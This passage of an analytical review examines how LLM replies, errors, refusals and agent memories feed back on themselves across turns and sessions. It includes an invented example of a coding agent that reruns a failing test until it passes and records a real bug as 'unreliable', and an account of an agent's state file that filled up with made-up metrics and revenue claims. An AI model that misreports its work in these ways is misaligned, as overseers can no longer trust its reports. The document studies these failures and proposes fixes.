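That growth has to stop eventually. The developer may cap reply length, the context window may fill up, or the user may complain or leave. The gain probably also falls as replies get longer, because training data contains few 5,000-word answers to short questions. If so, even a bias that starts with a gain above 1 eventually settles, though at a high level. A new conversation normally starts again at 180 words, unless the agent reads text it stored earlier.

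### Ten replies are not enough to tell

If the average of all past replies counts, as the experiments by Tian and by Li and colleagues suggest, the formula becomes

eₙ₊₁ = g × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n + b.

The resting point is the same, but replies approach it more slowly. The table again uses a normal length of 150 words and a push of 30.

| Gain | Resting length | Tenth reply if only the last reply counts | Tenth reply if all past replies count |
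|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 210 | 210 | 204 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 284 | 234 |
| 1 | None | 450 | 265 |
| 1.2 | None | 929 | 308 |

With averaging, replies still grow without limit at a gain of 1.2, but the growth slows because each new reply changes the average less. Growth would accelerate only at a gain above 2. Someone who saw replies grow from 180 words to about 265 over ten rounds could not tell whether the growth would stop. Most experiments on these loops last between 8 and 20 rounds, so a curve that seems to flatten is weak evidence that reply length will settle. Measuring the gain gives better evidence.

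Huang and colleagues replaced each past reply with a one-sentence summary, which removed nearly all of its length, and the next reply became about 25% shorter. If the old and new replies were about equally long, the gain for reply length was roughly 0.25, and a push of 30 words would settle at an excess of 40 words. Hristov's results for reasoning suggest a gain between 0.27 and 0.4, so the excess would settle between 41 and 50 words.

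These estimates are rough, partly because the summaries removed content as well as length. A very large cut in the history also gives only the average gain over that range, and the gain for a reply that is slightly too long could be higher or lower.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The best evidence for compounding comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which studies arithmetic errors, not reply length. The model first receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. Each user message then names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the total. If the first word is "alarm" (88) and the second is "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

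All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, got through 15 words without a mistake less than half the time. The error rate rose as the conversation went on, although a constant rate of 4.5% would have been enough to explain that result, since 0.955¹⁵ is about 0.5. Sinha and colleagues counted a reply as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically spoil later replies.

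The rise in errors could come from the longer context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy on the 100th reply. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the 100th reply was less accurate than the first, so the length of the context did some harm. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

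Planted errors also made larger models less accurate. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the 100th reply after a correct history, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. This supports the idea that models treat their earlier replies as examples, because larger models are generally better at learning from examples.

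By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking enabled stayed stable on the 100th reply even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers, not likely continuations. The second is that the software removes old reasoning from the history, so the model works out each reply afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals, which supports the second reason.

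Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not help in the same way. Gemma3 models still made more mistakes when the history contained more mistakes. The loop also affected the form of replies, making them shorter and less useful. When the history contained answers without reasoning, models stopped writing out their reasoning after a few rounds, although their instructions still asked for it.

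Thinking probably doesn't protect models from every kind of carry-over. Huang and colleagues found context pollution in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies, even though it reasons before it answers. Thinking works unusually well for a running total because the model can ignore its old answers and add up the numbers again, but in most conversations it needs some of what it said before.

More errors after more errors do not have to end in a spiral. Let f(q) be the error rate of the next reply when a share q of past replies is wrong. Errors settle where f(q) = q. Suppose that a model makes mistakes 5% of the time after a perfect history and 65% of the time after an entirely wrong one, with a straight line in between:

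f(q) = 0.05 + 0.6 × q.

Suppose the error rate starts at 5% and the gain is 0.6. The rate then settles at 0.05 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5%, so self-conditioning could multiply the error rate by 2.5 without increasing it further.

Because an error rate has to stay between 0% and 100%, a straight line can't give a gain above 1 here, but a curve that is steep in the middle can. The model could then settle at either a low or a high error rate, and an unlucky run of early mistakes could push it from the low one to the high one. Sinha and colleagues measured this curve at the 100th reply, so their experiment could show which case applies, but they used it only to show that accuracy falls.

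They also looked for similar behavior in records of agents that had failed at realistic tasks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The estimates depend on the researchers' own reading of the records. The estimates also exclude runs in which an agent made a mistake and recovered, so they don't show how often errors compound.

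### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that models' departures from their instructions level off. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token were from those of GPT-4.1, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)), summed over all possible tokens y,

where q(y) is the probability from the tested model and p(y) is the one from GPT-4.1. The divergence is zero if the two models agree completely.

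In one task, a model rewrote a passage over eight rounds. Each version had to have three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words in total, while the user increasingly pushed for a chatty style and personal anecdotes. In another task, the model played a customer of an online shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated in both tasks but did not keep growing.

In the customer task, reminders of the goal in rounds 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.5% for Qwen2-7B and 11.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. Another model rated how well the replies fit the customer's goal and character, and the average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

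Dongre and colleagues see a restoring force in these results, which pulls a model back toward an equilibrium. To estimate it in the rewriting task, they fitted a line to the change from one round to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + c × Dₜ.

A negative slope c means that high divergence tends to fall, and the equilibrium is −a / c. Adding Dₜ to both sides turns this into the formula for reply length, with a as the push and 1 + c as the gain:

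Dₜ₊₁ = a + (1 + c) × Dₜ.

| Model, without reminders | Slope c | Gain 1 + c | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |

The first two gains are close to zero, so the divergence in one round barely predicts the divergence in the next. Independent rolls of a die would give the same result. The roll after a six is usually lower, and a line fitted to the change from each roll to the next, plotted against the first roll, has a slope of about −1. The fitted slopes are therefore what we would expect if there were no feedback at all, and they don't show a restoring force.

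An eight-round task has only seven changes from one round to the next, which is very little data for fitting a line. With reminders, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.444, a gain of −1.44. Taken literally, this would mean that the swings grow every round instead of settling. Reminders lowered that model's estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised Llama-3.1-70B's from 14.8 to 15.7.

The choice of GPT-4.1 as the reference is a bigger problem for studying feedback, because it read the same history as the tested model, including the tested model's replies. If a wordy history made both models wordier, the divergence between their probabilities could stay flat while replies got longer. The results make it unlikely that the tested models moved steadily away from GPT-4.1, but they can't rule out a habit that both the tested models and GPT-4.1 picked up from the same text.

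In one published example, Llama-3.1-8B had a limit of 130 words. Its first three rewrites were 118, 170 and 160 words long, and its fourth, after a reminder, was 125. If the two long rewrites had strongly influenced the fourth, it should have been long too. But the reminder restated the limit, so this single example mainly shows that a clear instruction can outweigh the influence of two long replies.

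### When a model sees its bias and corrects it

A gain can also be negative, so that an excess in past replies reduces the excess in the next reply. With a push of 30 words and a gain of −0.5, the excess goes from 30 words to 15, then 22.5, then about 19, and settles at 20, so the history weakens the bias.

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36 multiple-choice questions. They asked each question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation where the model could see its earlier answers. When asked to pick a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but chose each digit about 10% of the time when it could see its earlier picks.

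The B-score of an answer is the difference between these two shares, P(separate) − P(same conversation), so the answer 7 has a B-score of about 0.6. A high score means the model gives the answer less often when its earlier answers are in the conversation.

The size of the correction depended on the type of question. For random choices, the share of GPT-4o's favorite answer fell from 77% to 29%. It fell from 68% to 39% for hard factual questions, but only from 89% to 68% for questions about preferences. In a mock vote for the 2024 US presidential election, GPT-4o chose Biden every time in both settings.

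This pattern suggests that models correct a bias when the request gives them a standard to check their earlier replies against. Someone who asks for random digits is asking for variety, so a string of sevens is visibly wrong. A question about the moons of Mars sets no standard for length, and nothing in the history marks the last two replies as too long. An explicit word limit would supply that standard, which may be why it can shorten replies when a long history alone does not.

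Alternatively, a model may switch answers just because a person who asks the same question 30 times seems dissatisfied. Vo and colleagues kept the wording of the question constant, apart from the order of the choices, but the repetition itself could still suggest dissatisfaction. One could test this by repeating the question while replacing the sevens in the conversation history with a mix of digits. If 7 became common again, the model must have been reacting to its own earlier answers.

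### How quickly an influence fades

The sums of probabilities that Simhi and colleagues reported for refusals, agreement and false answers can also show how long an influence lasts. They model a conversation as a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A reply either shows the behavior or does not. If pₜ is the probability that reply t shows it, then

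pₜ₊₁ = c + λ × pₜ,

where c is now the probability of the behavior after a reply without it, and λ is the extra probability after a reply with it. This has the same form as the formula for length, with λ as the gain. The value of λ is the reported sum, known as the trace, minus 1.

On one set of questions, c was 0.33 for refusal and λ was 0.57. The expected long-run refusal rate is therefore 0.33 / (1 − 0.57) = 77%, close to the 73% that Simhi and colleagues observed. The table shows how the first reply affects later ones in this chain.

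| Replies later | Chance of refusal if the first reply was a refusal | Chance of refusal if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% |
| 2 | 84% | 52% |
| 3 | 81% | 63% |
| 4 | 79% | 69% |

The gap shrinks by the factor λ with each reply, so after n replies it is λⁿ times its original size. The average λ over the six sets of questions was 0.31, which leaves about 1% of an influence after four replies. The highest value, 0.59 for refusal, leaves about 12%. At these values, a habit usually fades within a few replies, although Simhi and colleagues describe models as stuck in a "cyclic feedback loop" in a plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

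The chain may underestimate how long the influence lasts, because it includes only the last reply. Simhi and colleagues found that the replies two and three steps earlier also mattered, though much less than the most recent one. The method also can't detect runaway, because λ is a difference between two probabilities and so can't be greater than 1. A reply either is a refusal or isn't, so refusal can't keep increasing within a reply the way length can.

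The larger problem is still that neighboring questions were similar. Two other tests by Simhi and colleagues help measure how much of λ this similarity explains. In one, they shuffled the questions. In the other, they used questions that had come up both after a reply with the behavior and after one without it, and compared the answers in the two cases. The table gives λ for each test.

| Behavior and question set | Similar questions together | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous reply |
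|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Deferring to an unsure user | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Deferring to a confident user | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The last column is the most useful because it keeps the question the same and varies only what came before it. On that evidence, most of the persistence in refusals came from similar questions, but much of the persistence in deferring to the user remained when the question was held constant. An average of 0.10 would leave only 1% of an influence after two replies.

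That column covers only Llama-3.1-8B, while the others are averages over three models. Simhi and colleagues also did not plant the previous reply, so conversations that had just produced a refusal had usually contained different questions from those that had not. They acknowledge that their results do not prove causation.

Two commercial models gave similar results on the four sets without refusals. When similar questions were grouped together, λ averaged 0.11 for GPT-5 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.18 for the open models. For the same reason, these values probably overstate the influence of the history.

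### Models talking to copies of themselves

A small bias should be most likely to run away in a conversation between two copies of the same model, because both speakers share the bias and no user changes the subject.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of a model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, one arguing for and the other against. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, and subtracted the average for the topic. Replies from different models started close together, then moved apart, and each model's replies ended up in their own region. The same thing happened when both copies had a neutral role, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. They call these regions attractors, a term for states that a system tends to reach and stay in.

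Their numerical test of separation is weaker than it looks. For each model, they divided the average squared distance to the nearest other model's final replies by the spread of the model's own. They took a score above 1 as evidence that the regions are separate, and all eight models passed, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. But the score can be written as

S = 1 + (W′ + d²) / W,

where W is the spread of the model's own final replies, W′ is the spread of the other model's, and d is the distance between their centers. It can never be below 1. Two models with exactly the same range of final replies would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence that each model has its own destination.

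As Ko and Geiping recount, Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols with a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One explanation, from Alexander (2025), is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone.

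That explanation implies a gain above 1, at least at first. The conversation then stayed at a point where it could hardly become more grateful or more abstract. So the same conversation can appear to run away in its early turns and settle in its later ones. It also shows that feedback doesn't always increase verbosity, since this loop ended in a narrower vocabulary rather than longer explanations.

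Newer models do something similar. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic phases in the first half of a conversation and stayed in them, though some conversations never got there. These results need some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified all the conversations, including its own, and had to fit each one into a sequence of six phases based on earlier accounts of spiritual bliss.

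A loop can also end in a cycle. Ko and Geiping cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who had models paraphrase a text repeatedly, each time starting from the last version. The text eventually alternated between two versions. They also cite Tacheny (2026), who found that the wording of the prompt strongly influences whether repeated rewriting converges or keeps producing something new.

None of these self-talk results measures reply length, and a conversation with a person should be more stable. Suppose each reply repeats 0.5 of the excess length in the model's own last message and 0.4 of the excess in the other speaker's, then adds 30 words. Between two copies of the model, the gains add up to 0.9, and the excess settles at 30 / 0.1 = 300 words. With a user whose messages stay at their normal length, only the 0.5 counts, and the excess settles at 30 / 0.5 = 60 words. If the 0.4 were 0.6 instead,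 the excess between the two copies would keep growing, but with the user it would still settle at 60 words.

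## What changes when an agent stores its own words in memory?

When an agent saves notes and reads them in later sessions, a mistake in the notes can persist for weeks, and repeated rewriting can remove the details that made them useful. The evidence for both effects comes from task scores, not reply length.

### From a task to a note and back

*LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with very long contexts, includes tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting files that remain available in later conversations. With tools like these, the loop has five steps, illustrated here with an invented example.

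1. **Act.** A coding agent runs a program's tests. The payment test fails, then passes on a second run.
2. **Write.** The agent writes a note: "The payment test is unreliable. Rerun it if it fails."
3. **Save.** The software stores the note in a file, and the conversation ends.
4. **Retrieve.** A week later, the agent works on the same program, and the software copies the note into its context.
5. **Act on the note.** The payment test now fails because of a real bug. The agent reruns it until it happens to pass, then changes the note to "The payment test is known to be unreliable."

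The new wording sounds better established than the old, although the agent has learned nothing about the test.

Unlike a conversation's history, the note survives a restart and even a switch to a different model. It also contains only what the agent chose to keep, and here the agent left out the evidence. During the first conversation, the model could have reread the error message and noticed that it pointed to a bug, but a week later it has only its own conclusion. Compaction can cause the same loss within a single conversation.

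### Copying the answer to a similar task

Some agents store whole answers instead of notes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. For each new task, software finds the most similar stored tasks and shows them and their answers to the model as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

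Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's new answer resembled the stored answer. They call this experience-following. For example, they used a plagiarism detector to compare code, and they compared driving paths by the distance between them. They did not compare the length of answers.

This correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks should have similar answers anyway. In a more convincing test with the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same examples for each task but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. The agent did better straight away, and when it had been saving all its answers, the advantage also grew over time. The tasks were the same in both versions, so the difference must have come from mistakes in the stored answers. In another test, they added random errors to the driving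 agent's starting memory, and its success rate dropped sharply within 500 tasks even though it saved nothing new.

### What to save and what to delete

Xiong and colleagues then compared four rules for saving. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples and attempted between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The table shows the share they got right.

| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
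|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that match the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The first two agents did worse when they saved every answer than when they saved nothing. The first three results for network attacks are too close to tell apart. The last row is a best case, because an agent in real use rarely has the correct answer to check against.

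Even a crude filter can help a lot. The hospital agent's filter accepted an answer if the model had declared the task finished, and this more than doubled the agent's accuracy compared with saving every answer. But the driving agent did worse when a language model judged which answers to save than when no new examples were added, so a filter can also let through enough bad answers to do harm.

The invented example of self-conditioning, with mistakes 5% of the time after correct answers and 65% after wrong ones, shows why a filter can work. Without a filter, the error rate settled at 12.5%. Now add one that rejects four out of five wrong answers and no correct ones. If q is the error rate, the share of wrong answers in memory is

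m = 0.2q / (1 − 0.8q),

and the error rate settles where q = 0.05 + 0.6m, at about 5.7%. The filter misses a fifth of the mistakes but removes most of the damage from feedback, because few wrong answers become examples.

Deleting stored answers is a second chance to remove bad examples. Xiong and colleagues tested one rule that deletes answers the software has rarely or never retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. Another rule looks at how well the agent did on the tasks for which it used a stored answer as an example. After a minimum number of uses, the software deletes the answer if

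(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k ≤ β,

where k is the number of uses, s₁ to sₖ are the scores on those tasks, and β is a threshold. For the hospital agent, with true scores, β was 0.7 and the minimum was five uses.

| Deletion rule | Hospital records, true scores | Answers left in memory | Network attacks, true scores | Network attacks, scores from a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 1,012 | 63.3% | 60.7% |
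| Little-used answers | 39.0% | 302 | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| Answers with poor results | 42.7% | 784 | 67.7% | 53.1% |
| Both | 42.9% | 248 | 63.5% | 53.8% |

The hospital agent performed no worse after the software deleted 70% of its memory for lack of use. Deleting answers with poor results improved both agents when the scores were accurate, but lowered the network agent's performance by more than seven points when a language model supplied the scores. A bad judge does more harm when deleting answers than when saving them, because it can delete good examples that the agent already had.

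With true scores, nearly all the stored answers were correct, so most of the deleted ones were correct but made poor examples. In the version of the study published at ACL, a language-technology conference, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe the results of later tasks as free quality labels for what is in memory, which is true only if the agent finds out whether those tasks succeeded.

### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

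Many agents store general lessons instead of old answers, and the model revises these lessons as it gains experience. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes agents better over time. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, scores rose for about 20 updates and then declined. On the WebShop shopping test, the score was 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples but 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

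In one test, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The puzzles were based on ARC-AGI, a collection of visual reasoning problems. Each has ten pairs of colored grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by recoloring the largest shape. The researchers gave the model the correct program for each puzzle in turn, and it revised its lessons every time. After ten rounds through the set, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it could solve 18.

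The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of 54% on the puzzles, but in the body of the paper, GPT-5.4 still solved about 54% of them and failed on about 46%.

Even the corrected figure probably overstates the damage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeated the test ten times, and GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% when it revised its lessons after every puzzle and 70.0% when it wrote them all at once, a method that had seemed almost harmless in the original run. One likely reason for the drop is that GPT-5.4 first solved some of the 19 puzzles by luck.

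Zhang, Lin and colleagues also collected the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory. Its average score on them was 58.5%. If it solved the original 19 every time, they would be among the 33, and the average would be at least (19 + 14 × 0.5) / 33 = 79%. So GPT-5.4 does not reliably solve those 19 without memory, and 100% is too high a starting point.

On the 33 puzzles, which give a fairer estimate, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten, so repeated revision reduced its accuracy by about a third. The first round had a larger effect than the small change in the average suggests. After it, GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the puzzles in all ten runs and solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons apparently made it more reliable on the puzzles they fit and unable to solve the rest.

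In one published example, after ten rounds through the 19 puzzles, the memory contained a single lesson: treat the largest shape as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the shapes inside. GPT-5.4 was then given a new puzzle whose rule was just to erase every shape of one color. It followed the lesson and produced an empty grid. Without the memory, it passed all ten tests for that puzzle.

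### What caused the loss

Zhang, Lin and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could do to its lessons while keeping the puzzles and their order the same. They then measured its accuracy on 50 new puzzles.

| What the agent does after each puzzle | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrites its lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, with the old ones in view | 64.0% |
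| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the correct programs and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

With no memory at all, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6%.

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but letting the agent see its old lessons seems to matter about as much. An agent that could add and delete lessons scored 20.8 points higher than one that could also rewrite them. An agent that could only add lessons scored 20.0 points higher when it couldn't see the old ones. The second gap is a direct effect of feedback, since the only difference is whether the model reads its own earlier words before writing new ones. The middle three figures are reported without margins of error, and with 50 puzzles each could easily be off by seven points. Hiding the old lessons stopped helping when the model processed eight puzzles at a time, perhaps because it then made far fewer updates.

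On a web page about the study, first author Dylan Zhang attributes the loss to how models produce text. The model generates each revision anew, but the software saves it as if it were a record, and the next revision starts from it. Specific details are the hardest to predict, so they are the most likely to drop out. In one run, GPT-5-mini made 50 revisions to its lesson about recoloring the largest shape. The first version mentions "max size", but the last mentions only a "derived per-object numeric attribute", which doesn't specify what to measure.

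Accuracy fell by less than four points with up to about 790,000 tokens of other puzzles added to the context, so the amount of text was not the problem.

It is less clear how much this affects newer models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let four of them manage their own memory over 400 steps. All four finished below their best score, but a score that fluctuates usually will. GPT-5.5 solved 39 of 50 puzzles without memory, 40 at its best with memory and 34 at the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 14, 20 and 9 respectively. These numbers are small, so they are weak evidence that a long-used memory is worse than none.

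The simplest remedy is to keep the original record. On ALFWorld, the test with household chores, GPT-5.4-mini completed 91% of tasks with a separate record of each past task, 57% to 75% with lessons from three published methods, and 52% with no memory. The records were also summaries, but a model had written them once and never revised them, which suggests that repeated revision does more harm than summarizing. Lessons can still be useful. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one type of lesson and at most 70% with records.

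### Memory that shrinks

When an agent rewrites its own memory, the memory can become much shorter and the agent less accurate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, followed an agent on AppWorld that rewrote its whole memory at every step. At step 60, the memory was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without any memory. They call this context collapse.

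Zhang, Lin and colleagues recorded a similar case on ALFWorld, where GPT-5-nano merged 50 notes totaling 48,506 characters into a single note of 1,960 characters. They tested three models with this memory on 48 tasks. After the merge, the smallest model completed 29 tasks, down from 35; the middle one completed 26, down from 36; and the largest completed 24, down from 37. All three still did better than with no memory.

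These collapses are sudden, whereas a constant gain would change reply length gradually. A long reply stays in a conversation's history even if the next one is short, but a rewritten memory replaces everything before it, so one bad rewrite is enough to cause a collapse. Both cases were probably chosen because they are dramatic, and neither study reports how often such collapses happen.

Memory can also become generic without a sudden collapse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues cite research in which repeated attempts to improve a prompt for writing software tests kept producing nearly the same bland instruction, a tendency they call brevity bias. Methods can also err toward verbosity. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) attributes "brevity or verbosity biases" to earlier methods, and its own method produced contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

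To prevent collapse, Zhang, Hu and colleagues split the memory into short entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. The model proposes a few new entries at a time, and ordinary software adds them and removes near-duplicates. The model never rewrites the whole memory, so it can't erase everything in one step. Agents scored 10.6% higher on average with this method than with the methods the researchers compared it to.

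The method doesn't seem to prevent a slower decline. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested it on AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini finished 50 points below its best score, a drop far too large to attribute to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 10 points below its best.

### Invented figures that stayed in the file

In *Stateful Agents*, Tim Kellogg, who builds an agent called Strix, offers a broader hypothesis about how memory reinforces itself. He argues that an agent interprets new information in light of what it has stored and then stores the result, so its existing memory affects what it adds later. He compares this to gravity because the closer an agent gets to one set of ideas, the harder it is for the agent to move away. As a remedy, he suggests giving the agent a large supply of information very different from what it already has.

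Kellogg offers this as a way of thinking about agents and doesn't measure it. His examples are posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some agents drifted into the same few themes while others wrote about real security problems. The puzzle experiment supports part of the idea, because GPT-5.4 wrote less useful lessons when it could see its old ones. But that result doesn't establish that the influence grows at every step, as Kellogg's comparison with gravity requires.

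A possible example comes from *How My AI Agent's Memory Created an Optimism Feedback Loop*, by a developer who posts as Boucle. The agent wakes every 15 minutes, reads a file that describes its current state, does some work and writes a new summary. After about 100 cycles, the developer had another language model read the full history. The state file listed "99.8% recall accuracy", "94.3% uptime" and an 89% rate of recovery from problems, but nothing had ever measured any of these. It also called the project an "EXTRAORDINARY SUCCESS" and estimated its potential revenue at 8,500 to 17,000 euros a month, though the project had no outside users and no revenue.

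Boucle explains this as gradual inflation, in which "seems to work well" became "high reliability" and then "99.8% accuracy". That may be right, but the post doesn't include the intermediate summaries, so the model could also have invented the figure in one cycle and copied it unchanged after that. If the claim grew with each summary, the agent needs a rule against exaggeration, but if the figure was invented once, checking each number when it first appears would be enough. Another reason for caution is that the post is one person's account of one agent, and parts of it read as if the agent wrote them.

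The developer's repairs would help in either case. The state file now contains short entries such as "revenue: 0" instead of a written summary, and a script checks the entries against their sources. If the file lists 161 passing tests, for example, the script runs the tests and counts how many pass. At the end of each cycle, the agent has to answer three questions, including "What is still zero?" The developer doesn't report how well the repairs worked over time. The repairs also cover only claims that software can check, which excludes claims such as "the user prefers long answers."

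### Whether wordiness spreads through notes

None of these studies and accounts documents an agent whose stored notes made its replies longer or changed their tone. The closest example for tone is the "EXTRAORDINARY SUCCESS" in Boucle's file, but it appeared in the agent's notes to itself, and the post doesn't describe any effect on how the agent wrote to people.

The clearest case of spreading language comes from another ALFWorld run by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in which GPT-5-nano revised a memory 200 times. After 20 revisions, the memory's 42 notes covered many different points. After 200, 21 of its 38 notes contained nearly the same advice, to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved looking at something under a lamp. Two other notes were exact duplicates of each other. Over the same period, the number of tasks that the largest model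 completed fell from 41 to 22. This doesn't prove that style spreads, because the notes partly repeat content, but it shows that one phrase can spread through much of a memory.

An experimenter could directly test whether the style of stored notes affects reply length by storing the same facts about a user in two versions, one concise and one padded with headings and repetition, then starting many new conversations with each and comparing the length of the replies. The instructions in the notes could also affect length. If an agent writes "the user likes thorough explanations" after one request for detail, that short note could lengthen replies in every later session.

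If wordiness does spread this way, keeping full records, the best remedy for errors, could make it worse. Full records preserve the evidence behind a claim, but also the model's old replies, including any padding, and the software may show those replies to the model as examples to follow. Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries of earlier replies made new replies shorter. An agent could keep both short factual notes and full records, reading the notes by default and opening a record only when it needs to check a note.

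## What can be done during a conversation to break the loop?

A user or developer can remove the model's earlier replies, replace them with shorter text, or leave them in place and tell the model to write less. Replacing earlier replies with summaries made later ones about 25% shorter, and instructions to write minimal code more than halved the length of a program. Researchers tested most of the other methods on task scores, so their effect on length can only be inferred.

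The simple model of reply length suggests when each approach is worth the trouble. Removing old replies stops the feedback, while an instruction or a length setting weakens the constant push toward long replies. With a push of 30 words, the excess settles at these levels:

| Gain | Nothing changed | No feedback | Half the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 words | 30 words | 20 words |
| 0.8 | 150 words | 30 words | 75 words |

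The rough estimates of the gain for length range from about 0.25 to 0.4. If they are right, an instruction that halves the push toward long replies reduces steady wordiness more than cleaning the history does. Cleaning the history is more useful after one unusually long reply, or when the model keeps repeating a mistake, which a request for brevity won't fix.

### Removing past replies

The simplest method is to start a new conversation. Huang and colleagues found WildChat users who had abandoned one chat for another. Starting over removes every reply that the model could copy, but it also removes everything the user said. The user has to restate the requirements for a follow-up, so this method works better for a new request.

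A sliding window keeps only the most recent rounds. The latest reply is always among them, so a habit can pass from each reply to the next long after the reply that started it has dropped out of the window. This seems to have happened to the maze agents with planted pacing in their history.

Clip Context, a method from *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, lets the conversation history grow to an upper limit, H, and then cuts it sharply to L rounds.

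1. After each round, the software adds the new message and reply to the history.
2. If the history now has fewer than H rounds, the model reads all of it before its next reply.
3. If the history has reached H rounds, the software deletes everything except the latest L.

With H = 12 and L = 1, the model reads between 1 and 11 past rounds. The average is six, so a six-round window is a fair comparison. Wan and colleagues tested both on eight tasks, including mazes, online shopping, household chores and the word game Hangman. They also tried a version that makes the same cut but keeps a model-written summary of the deleted rounds. These are average task scores out of 100:

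| Model | Full history | Six-round window | Cut with summaries | Clip Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

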